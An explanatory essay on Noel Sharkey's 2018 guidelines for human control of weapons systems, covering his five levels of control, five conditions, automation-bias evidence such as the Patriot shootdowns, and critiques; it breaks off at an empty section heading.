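# Noel Sharkey's guidelines for the human control of weapons systems

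## The paper and the debate it entered

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* is a paper of about four pages by Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). ICRAC is a group of experts who want governments to ban autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. It issued the paper on 10 April 2018, the second day of a week of talks on such weapons in Geneva. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, the political scientist Frank Sauer, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey and other ICRAC members commented on the paper beforehand.

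Sharkey argues that lawful control of a weapon requires giving a person the information and time to deliberate, and that merely having a human somewhere in an attack is not enough. People can reason quickly and effortlessly, or slowly and with effort. When they reason quickly, they tend to accept what a computer proposes, so a person who only approves or vetoes a machine's choice of target will probably let its mistakes through.

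To make the idea of human control usable, Sharkey sorts it into five levels. At Level 1, a person deliberates about a target before starting an attack. At Level 2, a program offers a list of targets and the person chooses one. At Level 3, the program selects a target and the person must approve it. At Level 4, the program selects a target and the person has a limited time to veto it. At Level 5, the program selects and attacks targets alone. The paper closes with five conditions that he considers necessary for control to be meaningful.

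### Sharkey, ICRAC and the Geneva talks

Sharkey worked in robotics before he turned to weapons. *Shaping international policy and stimulating international public debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a case study that the University of Sheffield wrote for an assessment of its research, describes his earlier work on neural networks that learn to steer a robot round obstacles, move its arm or work out where it is. In 2005 he turned to the ethics of robots, particularly military ones, and in August 2007 he began a long press campaign with an opinion piece in *The Guardian*. In those years he argued mostly that robots lacked the perception and understanding to tell a fighter from a civilian, or to weigh civilian harm against military gain.

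The 2018 paper is about the person at the console instead. This change matters because the older argument was becoming dated. Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018) reports on a side event during the Geneva talks. It says that Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told delegates that experts in 2014 had not expected machines to become good at recognising objects, and that this was now possible. An argument from human judgement still holds when recognition software improves, although the human weakness would do less harm if there were fewer bad recommendations.

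Sharkey founded ICRAC in Sheffield in September 2009 with Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for international discussion of an arms control regime. The founders wanted that discussion to consider prohibiting armed autonomous systems, but only limiting the range and weapons of "man in the loop" ones. In April 2013 ICRAC helped to launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. States held their first expert meeting on the subject in May 2014, and Sharkey (2014), in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, declared the first part of the mission accomplished. Two months later, *ICRAC’s new mission statement* (Sauer, 2014) announced a stronger demand, for a treaty to prohibit the development, testing, production and use of autonomous weapons in all circumstances. Sharkey therefore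 already favoured a ban when he wrote the guidelines, and had a reason to set a high standard for acceptable control. The research he relies on comes from outside the campaign, from psychology and from studies of how people work with machines.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause combatants unjustifiable suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The restrictions are in protocols on particular weapons, which members add to the treaty. There are five protocols so far. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counted 126 member states in July 2023. Protocol IV, adopted in 1995, banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them, which makes it an obvious precedent for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. But the CCW works by consensus, so a few unwilling governments can hold up an agreement.

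After three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, CCW members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in December 2016. Non-governmental organisations may attend it. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the conclusions of the group's first session, in November 2017, including a need to look further into how people and machines interact when armed forces use such weapons. Sharkey's paper came out at the next session, from 9 to 13 April 2018. He read out an ICRAC statement on human control on 11 April and explained the levels to delegates at the campaign's side event the next day.

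### Why the law needs a human judgement

The GGE had already agreed in 2017 that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Sharkey's argument depends on three duties under IHL. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and direct attacks only at military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the objective, choose their means and methods with civilians in mind, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

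These duties fall on people. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, based its argument on this point in a background paper for the CCW expert meeting of April 2016. It argued that a weapon that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle carries out a process rather than applying the law, so a human commander has to foresee the results and judge whether each attack is lawful. The organisation acknowledged a gap in this argument, which is that IHL does not fix how large "an attack" may be. A commander who sends a weapon against a group of fighting vehicles in a small, familiar area can make an informed judgement. The more widely the same vehicles are scattered, the less the commander knows about what surrounds each one, and IHL sets no minimum for that knowledge.

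The Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs (2021) likewise regarded meaningful human control as essential for compliance with all three duties. But neither body's legal argument shows whether a particular person at a particular screen can make a judgment in the time available. Sharkey wanted to use the psychology of human-machine interaction to answer that question.

### The quarrel over words

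By April 2018 hardly anyone at the talks opposed human control in principle. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the side event that a basic consensus existed, though states variously wrote of control, judgement or intervention. It was much less clear what those words committed anyone to.

British policy had shown the problem five years earlier. In March 2013, a defence minister assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 compared this pledge with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, which describes a drone that searches an area and reports possible targets to a supervisor. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" from there to a drone that fires based on its own sensor data, and this would be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal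 principles. An official could still argue that the pledge and the doctrine are consistent, because a human sets some of the mission parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon.

Article 36 therefore asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", a phrase of its own making. It named three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information, including why anyone or anything has proposed this object as a target. A human being must start the attack by a positive action. And those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. (Sharkey's five conditions contain nothing on accountability; they concern the commander or operator at the time of the attack.)

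Article 36's favourite example is a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that it is time to do so. The organisation used it in a briefing for British members of parliament (Article 36, 2015), and the 2016 background paper based one of its two premises on it. The first premise is that a machine applying force without any human control is broadly unacceptable. The second, which uses the example, is that someone who presses the button "without cognitive clarity or awareness" does not control the attack in any substantive sense.

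In the example, the person who presses the button may not know why the computer marked the object or what is standing next to it. In that case, the computer has chosen the target and the person has only briefly delayed the strike. The example is effective because this person still fits many descriptions of a human in charge. Nothing happens until they act, their name can be logged, and a minister can truthfully say that a human authorised the strike.

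Military writers often use a different vocabulary, based on a "loop", meaning the process of selecting and engaging targets. The Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs gives the usual definitions, with examples, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report written jointly with a committee on international law. The last column below shows which of Sharkey's levels roughly match them.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Nearest level on Sharkey's scale |
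|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The weapon engages only targets that a human has selected | Tomahawk cruise missile | 1 to 3 |
| On the loop | The weapon selects and engages targets; a human can intervene | Goalkeeper gun on frigates, Patriot missile system | 4 |
| Out of the loop | The weapon selects and engages targets; no human can stop the attack | Harpy, a drone that hunts radar installations | 5 |

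Someone who approves a computer's proposal could be said either to have selected the target or only to have consented to the computer's selection, and the definition of "in the loop" does not settle which. It can put that person in the same class as a commander who has studied the target for an hour, whereas Sharkey's scale places them two levels apart. "On the loop" supervision can fail, as the Dutch council itself pointed out, because engagements can be too quick for the human supervisor to step in before the weapon hits the wrong target.

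The council also wrote of a "wider loop" that covers the whole targeting process: setting objectives, choosing the weapon, considering the likely consequences for civilians, and deciding to launch. In that sense people play a crucial part even in a Harpy attack, although none of them knows which radar the drone will strike. The commander decides to use force earlier, when deploying and activating the weapon. Sharkey does not accept this as control. He places any weapon that chooses and strikes its own targets at Level 5, however careful the planning before launch. The two sides disagree about when human judgement has to take place, and a better definition of the loop would not settle this.

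The United States avoided both vocabularies. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the directive in force when Sharkey wrote, required that the people who command or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. In August 2018, four months after the guidelines, a US government white paper explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that no fixed level of judgement suits every context. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the standard does not require manual control of the weapon, but it does require human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. This requirement comes close to the wider loop.

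Article 36 preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because it is more general, while what counts as "appropriate" varies with the context. But it conceded that either word stays vague until states specify the control they have in mind, and it offered "meaningful human control" as a way to structure the debate. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, observed that people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase, which left unclear what humans were supposed to control. It noted that some would argue that good design and reliable functioning provide enough control without a person involved in each decision. It also cited an objection from Scharre that large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one of the minimum standards for meaningful control proposed in 2014.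 Anyone who tries to define the phrase, as Sharkey set out to do, has to address that objection.

### From 2014 to April 2018

Sharkey had published his answer four years before he brought it to the GGE, in a February 2014 article with Maya Brehm for a Catalan peace institute. Brehm was then a consultant to Article 36, and members of its staff belonged to ICRAC, so any similarity between the two organisations' accounts of human control should not count as independent agreement.

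Sharkey and Brehm (2014), in *Losing control of our humanity*, begin with the failings of machines. Shape detection can pick out a tank on a desert plain but has great difficulty among trees, and thermal imaging would struggle to tell a tank from a school bus. They then object that when governments promise "human control" or "in-the-loop", this could mean as little as pressing a button or programming a weapon for a mission. They misread the US directive, reporting that it required a human in the loop, for the time being, for decisions about lethal force. Its standard of appropriate judgement also covers autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit them. That two specialists misread the directive suggests how loosely the terms were defined.

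The article then lists all five levels, in the order Sharkey kept in 2018 and with much the same verdict on each. It also includes the substance of the five conditions, though not yet as a list, in its description of Level 1, under the name "engaged human control". A Level 2 system might be acceptable if it could meet the same requirements.

In *Staying in the loop*, a chapter in an academic volume on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons, Sharkey (2016) based the classification on the psychology of human decisions. The chapter concerns supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors a machine through a computer. Sharkey offered his levels as a replacement for the division of weapons into autonomous and semi-autonomous. He argued that targeting should balance the best of human abilities with the best of computer functions, and expected this to bring a greater humanitarian benefit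 than handing control to programs.

The 2018 paper is a summary for diplomats, and Sharkey refers readers to the chapter for the fuller analysis. Unlike the 2014 article, it opens with a primer on human reasoning and includes a warning about ranked lists of targets. Sharkey also separates the five conditions from Level 1 and replaces the term "engaged" with one delegates already knew, presenting the conditions as necessary for "meaningful human control".

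The wording of Level 1 changed too. In the 2014 version, a human "engages with and selects" a target and initiates any attack. In the 2018 version, a human "deliberates about" a target before initiating any attack. Sharkey gives no reason for the revision, but it fits the new emphasis on psychology because it focuses on how the person thinks about the target rather than on who picks it. It also loosens the top level of the scale, since a person could deliberate carefully about a target that a computer had found, and the new wording leaves unclear whether that would still be Level 1. Digital Watch's account of Sharkey's talk on 12 April, two days after the paper came out, still describes the first level as "human engagement in the selection of targets".

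## Why approving a computer's choice may not be control

Sharkey's case against approval and veto starts from the distinction between quick and slow reasoning, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Automatic reasoning, Kahneman's System 1, gets people through routine tasks such as riding a bicycle. They need deliberative reasoning, his System 2, for something like a diplomatic decision. Sharkey does not number his steps, but the argument comes to this:

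1. To decide whether a target is lawful, a person has to deliberate.
2. Deliberation takes time, attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it.
3. Automatic reasoning starts first. It settles the matter if the person has no time to override it, or sees no need to because a computer has already supplied an answer.
4. Automatic reasoning produces errors that matter in targeting, such as certainty about an ambiguous object.
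5. So a person who only approves or vetoes a computer's choice will often fail to make the judgement that the law requires.

The conclusion that approval is not control holds in most cases, but not all. Someone with an hour, the original sensor images and a habit of doubting the computer could deliberate properly before approving its proposal. Sharkey accepts this for Level 2, where a person chooses from a computer's list, but not for Level 3, where the person approves a single proposal. To justify the difference, he needs evidence that seeing only one proposal impairs people's judgement even when they aren't rushed.

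### What goes wrong in a quick judgement

Sharkey takes four properties of automatic reasoning from Kahneman. One is that people suppress doubt, so they treat something that might be a legitimate target as if it certainly were. Another is that they invent causes and intentions. In Sharkey's example, an observer sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck, links a few fragments of information into a story, and concludes that they are loading rifles. Researchers on supervisory control call this assimilation bias.

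People reasoning automatically will also probably accept a target that a computer suggests (automation bias) and then favour information that agrees with what they believe (confirmation bias). They judge by the evidence in front of them and do not ask what is missing. For example, they may mistake a man firing a rifle for a hostile fighter because they have not looked around and seen the wolf that is hunting his goats.

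The case against approval depends on automation bias, because it is the only one of these weaknesses that involves computers. The others would affect a hurried soldier with binoculars just as much. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, attributed to misidentification about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, US forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, an error very similar to Sharkey's muckrake example. Such cases support his claim that quick judgements are dangerous, but they give no reason to think that a computer's proposal makes such judgements worse, and a good recognition program might even have spotted the sickles.

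### The Tomahawk experiment

Sharkey's main evidence of automation bias in weapons control is an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings. He reports that when the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators using Level 3 control were significantly less accurate. The article he cites, Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), discusses automation bias but does not describe this experiment. It is mainly about the "moral buffer", Cummings's term for the way an interface can let people distance themselves from the harm they do.

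*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes the experiment. The US Navy was designing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. When a new target appeared, an operator would have to choose which missile already in the air to send, and the researchers wanted to know whether a computer should recommend one.

The researchers trained engineering undergraduates for about an hour and a half and kept the 64 who passed a quiz. Each student worked through two scenarios, using a printed table that showed which missiles could reach the new target and how much time remained to divert each one. In one scenario, the table also showed the computer's advice as circles ranking three candidate missiles from black (best fit) to white (poor fit). This advice was wrong for half of the students because they had a piece of intelligence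 that the algorithm could not take into account.

Students decided significantly faster with the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The advice made no significant difference to their overall accuracy (p = 0.222), but students with wrong advice gave significantly more wrong answers than those with right advice (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the aid seemed to induce a bias and that designers should change it or leave it out, though they cautioned that their test did not establish cause and effect.

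The experiment supports Sharkey's argument less than he suggests. Cummings and Guerlain used an older engineering scale that runs from 1, where the computer offers no help, to 10, where it ignores the human, and they say their experiment compared levels 1 and 2. Sharkey's Level 3, in which the program acts once a human approves, corresponds to level 5 on that scale, and his Level 4, in which the human has a veto, corresponds to level 6. The students chose from a ranked list and had no computer decision to approve. Their task was closest to Sharkey's Level 2, so the result supports his warning about ranked lists better than it supports his rejection of Level 3. They were also choosing a missile for a target that someone else had already assigned, and never had to judge whether the target was lawful.

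The experiment also does not show that operators at Level 1 do better. The significant difference was between wrong advice and right advice, and the researchers reported no separate test of wrong advice against no advice. Students with wrong advice also had an extra fact to weigh, so some of them might have failed even without advice. The choice of statistical test is doubtful too, because it was meant for paired answers, while right and wrong advice went to different students.

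Better evidence of the bias comes from other experiments that Cummings cites. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) made the missing comparison in a test of pilots dealing with ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots with accurate advice did better than pilots with none, and pilots with wrong advice did worse. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), 39 of 40 participants acted on incorrect automated directives, even though they could have checked other evidence that contradicted the computer. The bias therefore looks real, and in some conditions large. But the pilots were under time pressure, and Skitka's participants also had a tracking task to perform. Neither experiment shows how often people approve a bad proposal when they have plenty of time and nothing else to do, and a blanket rejection of Level 3 would need that evidence.

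### The Patriot shootdowns

As an example of Level 4, Sharkey cites two errors in "the 2004 Iraq war", which he blames on the demand for a fast veto. American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and by his account killed three pilots. The missiles in fact hit the Tornado on 22 March 2003 and the F/A-18 on 2 April 2003, and killed two pilots and a navigator. Sharkey probably took these mistakes from Cummings, whose 2006 article has almost the same sentence.

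Hawley, a psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot system, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, which is Sharkey's Level 3. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, which is Sharkey's Level 4.

The British inquiry into the first shootdown, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributory causes. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The computer's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were much too broad for the known threat from Iraq. A fault had probably cut the power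 to the electronic system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and little idea of what else was in the air. (The inquiry calls the battery "autonomous" for this reason, meaning that it was cut off from headquarters.)

The crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

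In the ministry's account, the crew decided to engage and then launched a missile, which sounds more like Level 3 than a failed veto. But Cummings, citing an Army report, states that Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto a computer's solution, and Hawley implies that the battery was in automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and found that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. The public record does not settle whether the crew approved the shot or failed to stop it.

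The second shootdown fits Level 4 better, though it is a strange example of hasty reasoning. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look before the system could fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) says that two batteries and a command centre all reported a missile, that each report made the other crews "increasingly confident", and that the command centre ordered the launch. In Hawley's account, however, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready" only to prepare, and did not know or remember that in automatic mode this would make the system fire. While searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile, the interceptor found the F/A-18.

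An Army board later held that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought this was hindsight. If his account is right, the officer believed he had yet to decide whether to fire, when all he had left was a veto. This is a serious problem with Level 4, but it comes more from how the system presents its state to the operator than from how people reason under pressure.

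The two cases do show what happens when a crew trusts a classifier in conditions it does not suit. The Defense Science Board pointed out that Patriot's protocol suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq there were nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very rare error was likely to hit one. By Hawley's count, two of the system's eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator oversight and control, which is the direction Sharkey wants, but did not propose abolishing automatic engagement. Hawley would keep it too, because a large salvo of missiles could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot.

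### Do people really reason in two ways?

Sharkey is too confident when he says that the division between automatic and deliberative reasoning is well established and supported by over 100 years of research. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) deny that thinking divides neatly into two types, with effortless thinking always unintended and hard to control. Fast judgements can also be good ones. Cummings and Guerlain note that experts often skip steps in a decision and still get the result they want. An experienced radar operator who recognises an airliner at a glance may be right more often than a novice who deliberates.

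Sharkey could drop the two systems of reasoning and keep most of his argument. Researchers directly observe automation bias when people accept wrong advice that they could have checked, and it matters little whether a separate kind of reasoning causes it. Hawley explains the Patriot failures without mentioning two systems. He thinks people are very poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and he quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When something goes wrong, the operators have already lost track of the situation and have to scramble to catch up.

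But the narrower argument is also easier to answer, because armed forces can try to reduce a bias that varies with the person, the equipment and the circumstances. Engineers can do little about automatic reasoning if it is a fixed part of the human mind and takes over whenever a computer offers an answer.

### Can training and design reduce the bias?

There is some evidence that automation bias can be reduced. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants in flight simulations made fewer errors of the kind it causes when they had to justify their strategies and results. To address the problem, Cummings and Guerlain planned a prototype in which the computer would find the missiles that could reach a target but would not recommend one. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,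 concluded from cases in driving, aviation and air defence that training, design and organisational processes can mitigate the bias. Training alone is unlikely to be enough, since the report also found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among pilots, who are highly trained.

After 2003, the Army began teaching Patriot crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when operators faced situations they had not trained for.

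It is also unclear who is most at risk. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries about national security decisions. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course could make them more likely to rely on AI too much. But the participants were members of the public, and people who operate weapons for a living may behave differently.

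Another remedy is to guarantee the operator time to decide. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a proposal by an American advocacy group, asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defensive systems. Five seconds is better than none, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. They lacked a wider picture of the airspace and training focused on identifying false alarms. The British inquiry thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, but only because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed.

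## The five levels and the five conditions

Sharkey's five levels sort weapons by how much of the decision a person makes, and his five conditions list what that person needs to make it properly. A weapon can do well by one measure and badly by the other. Guaranteed time, for example, helps only if the person still has a decision to make.

### From ten levels to five

Sharkey says only that he adapted his levels from research on how people supervise machines. The best-known scale in that research comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how operators remotely control undersea vehicles to search for, recover and handle objects, and set out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Cummings and Guerlain used this scale in the Tomahawk experiment. Sharkey's phrase "restricted time to veto"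 matches the version that engineers usually quote.

| Level on the older scale | What the computer does | Nearest level on Sharkey's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | 1 |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | 2 |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | 2 |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Between 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | 3 |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | 4 |
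| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | 5 |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | 5 |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | 5 |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human | 5 |

Five levels are easier to explain to diplomats, but they group together cases that differ in ways that matter for weapons. Sharkey's Level 2 covers both a program that shows every possible target and one that shows a shortlist. With a shortlist, the person cannot see what the program left out. Sharkey and Brehm wanted the person at Level 2 to pick the target where an attack is likely to cause the least civilian harm, which is impossible if the program left that target off the list.

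A program that suggests a single target has no clear place on Sharkey's scale, because his wording for Level 3 could cover two cases that the older scale separates. At level 4 of the older scale, an operator who accepts the suggestion still has to set up the attack, which takes time and gives another chance to notice a mistake. At level 5, the computer carries out the attack as soon as the operator agrees.

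Sharkey's Level 5 covers levels 7 to 10 of Sheridan's scale. He had little reason to separate them, since in all four the program acts without telling anyone first. Still, a commander who is told of a strike immediately may be able to call off the next one, unlike a commander who is never told.

Sharkey's top level, Level 1, describes how well the person thinks, which the older scale does not measure. His Levels 2 to 5 describe how a person and a program divide the work. A soldier who glances through a rifle sight and fires, without any computer, is at level 1 of the older scale. He does not reach Sharkey's Level 1, because he has not deliberated, and he does not fit Levels 2 to 5, because no program took part.

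The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) treats human control and automation as two separate scales, not one, and wants designers to aim high on both. Sharkey's single scale cannot represent a program that collected drone footage, marked every school near a target and estimated the blast radius, which would be highly automated but could also give the commander a much better understanding of the attack.

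### The verdict on each level

| Level | Who picks the target | What the human does | If the human does nothing | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human | Deliberates, then starts the attack | No attack | Ideal |
| 2 | The human, from a program's list | Chooses which targets to attack | No attack | Acceptable if the human demonstrably deliberates |
| 3 | The program | Approves or refuses | No attack | Unacceptable |
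| 4 | The program | Can veto within a limited time | The attack goes ahead | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program | Nothing | The attack goes ahead | Unacceptable |

Level 1 is ideal partly because of how Sharkey defines it. The one-line entry on the scale requires only deliberation, but his explanation also requires awareness of the target area, the ability to react to changes and a means to stop the attack. A commander who deliberates for hours over an old photograph would satisfy the entry but not the full explanation.

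At Level 2, the person has to assess whether an attack is necessary and appropriate, and whether any of the suggested targets is lawful. The right choice may be none of them, which is easy to forget when the task looks like choosing from a list. Sharkey worries most about ranked lists, because automation bias could lead people to accept the top target unless they have enough time and attention to think. He does not ask designers to drop the ranking. The ranking criterion would also matter, because if a program sorts targets by military value, attacking the top one could harm civilians the most.

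He rejects Level 3 because of automation bias, although the experiments behind that objection leave room for exceptions.

At Level 4, an attack goes ahead unless someone vetoes it within a short time. Sharkey objects that this time limit reinforces automation bias. He also objects on legal grounds. Under IHL, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must presume that the person is, but at Level 4 an operator who is still unsure when time runs out has in effect allowed the attack. This would be a problem even if the operator were perfectly unbiased. The legal objection is Sharkey's best argument against Level 4, though it has little force when the target is an incoming rocket.

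In the 2018 paper, Sharkey calls Level 5 weapons unacceptable because they select targets and apply force autonomously. This is hardly a reason, since it only restates the definition of Level 5. Sharkey and Brehm had at least argued that such weapons could not comply with international law. The five conditions supply another reason, because nobody takes part in choosing the target at Level 5.

### What would satisfy the conditions

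Sharkey sets five conditions for the person who commands or operates the weapon. That person must have:

1. "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" at the moment when a particular attack begins;
2. the ability to notice and respond to "any change or unanticipated situations" since the planning stage, for example if a target is no longer legitimate;
3. "active cognitive participation" in the attack;
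4. "sufficient time for deliberation" about what the targets are, whether attacking them is necessary and appropriate, and what harm the attack will probably cause incidentally or might cause by accident;
5. "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack".

Sharkey does not say how anyone would check the conditions. The word "full" in the first condition is a problem because no commander knows everything about a target area. A strict reading would rule out an attack on any building whose rooms nobody can see into. A workable reading would require recent information, from more than one source, about who and what is in the area. The information must still be accurate when the attack starts, so yesterday's photographs would not be enough.

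To meet the second condition, a commander needs either a live view of the target or an observer with a radio, and enough warning to act. Examiners could test this with an exercise in which a bus pulls up at the target after the planning is over, and record whether anyone notices and calls off the attack.

Active cognitive participation is the hardest condition to check, because an operator's click looks the same whether or not the operator thought about it. An armed force could ask operators to explain why a target is lawful and what would change their minds. It could also include false targets in an exercise and count how many the operators reject.

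Sharkey does not say how much time is sufficient, and probably no single figure would work, because deciding whether to attack a tank in an empty desert takes less thought than deciding whether to attack a man in an apartment block. But the person must at least have time to look at the evidence on each target and consider the harm to civilians. A commander who sets a quota of targets per hour therefore limits the time for deliberating on each one.

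Whether a weapon meets the fifth condition, that the commander can stop an attack, depends on when the attack counts as over. Nearly every weapon meets it if being able to cancel before launch is enough, but many ordinary weapons fail if the commander must be able to stop the attack right up to impact.

In his introduction, Sharkey promises to show which levels can "ensure the legality" of human control, but his five conditions are too weak to ensure it. He calls them "necessary", so a commander who lacks one does not have meaningful control, but one who meets all five can still break the law, for example by knowingly accepting far too much civilian harm. The conditions also don't require the weapon to hit what the commander aims at.

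In the statement that Sharkey read to the GGE on 11 April, ICRAC (2018) condensed the same content into three conditions: awareness with the ability to react, active participation with time to deliberate, and a means to stop the attack. ICRAC wanted these met for "each and every attack" but introduced them with the word "Ideally", which makes them sound like goals instead of minimum requirements.

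ICRAC also distinguished control by use from control by design. Control by use concerns what the operator must do under the rules on targeting, to which ICRAC added that states must satisfy the rules on human responsibility after an attack. Control by design means that a weapon must be incapable of operating without meaningful human control. Engineers could meet part of this requirement by building a launcher that stays locked without a live picture of the target, or for the first two minutes after a target appears on the screen, but they could not make the lock depend on whether the operator has thought about the target.

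### Do the levels or the conditions carry the argument?

A system can fail Sharkey's conditions even at a level of control he might accept. In a hypothetical case, a program lists 60 targets and an officer has 20 minutes to choose which to attack. This is Level 2, but it leaves an average of 20 seconds for each target. Nobody can examine the evidence and weigh the harm to civilians in that time, so the system fails the fourth condition, and probably the first and third.

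In the second case, a program recommends one building. A commander spends two hours checking the recommendation against drone footage and informants' reports that the program did not use, watches the building live, and can divert the missile until shortly before it lands. The program selected the target and a human had to approve it, so this is Level 3. Sharkey rejects Level 3, but the commander might meet all five conditions.

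Sharkey himself once took this view of Level 3. In his summary for an expert meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross in March 2014, he wrote that it "could be acceptable" given adequate time for deliberation, and that only Levels 4 and 5 posed unacceptable risks. A month earlier he and Brehm had called Level 3 unacceptable, and in 2018 he did so again. In the March summary he drew the line where doing nothing allows the attack to go ahead, whereas in the 2018 paper he drew it between a list of targets and a single proposed target, a much smaller difference. A designer could turn a single proposal into a list by adding a second, implausible target to the screen.

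The argument therefore depends on the conditions, which explain why Level 5 always fails, why Level 4 nearly always fails, and why Level 2 passes only sometimes. The conditions don't settle whether Level 3 passes, and Sharkey's verdict on it depends on a prediction that people will not deliberate. A later caveat, that the levels are "thought tools" and not definitive, fits the conditions better than the unqualified verdicts of 2018.

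There is still a case for a firm rule against Level 3. A government can specify in a treaty or manual which level it allows, but deliberation depends on what people do at the time. A commander under pressure may cut the time for each proposal from two hours to one minute, and will probably still report that someone deliberated. But the same pressure would affect people who choose from lists, so this reasoning also counts against Level 2.

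### A shell that nobody can recall

Once a crew fires an artillery shell, nobody can call it back. Suppose a commander has studied an ammunition dump for a day, has an observer watching it, and orders a single round. While the shell is in the air, a truck full of civilians drives up. The commander knows about the truck but can do nothing. If the second and fifth conditions apply until impact, the commander never had meaningful control, and the same is true of anyone who fires a rifle.

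Scharre raised a similar objection to an earlier standard, and Sharkey does not answer it in his paper. The fifth condition could be changed to require a means of stopping the attack only until launch, and between rounds if the crew fires several. But then a drone that searches for targets for six hours would also meet the condition, as long as its commander could have cancelled the launch.

Sharkey's fifth condition, which requires a means of stopping the weapon in flight, would be better if it depended on how much can change after launch. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, at a point that a person chose, so the condition would need an exception for such weapons. A drone that searches for hours may strike something that was not there when it took off, so its commander needs a way to watch it and stop it.

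Artillery also complicates the idea that "a commander or operator" meets every condition personally. An observer sees the target, an officer decides, and a crew elsewhere fires. If the conditions apply to the whole team, the observer's information has to reach the officer in time.

### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

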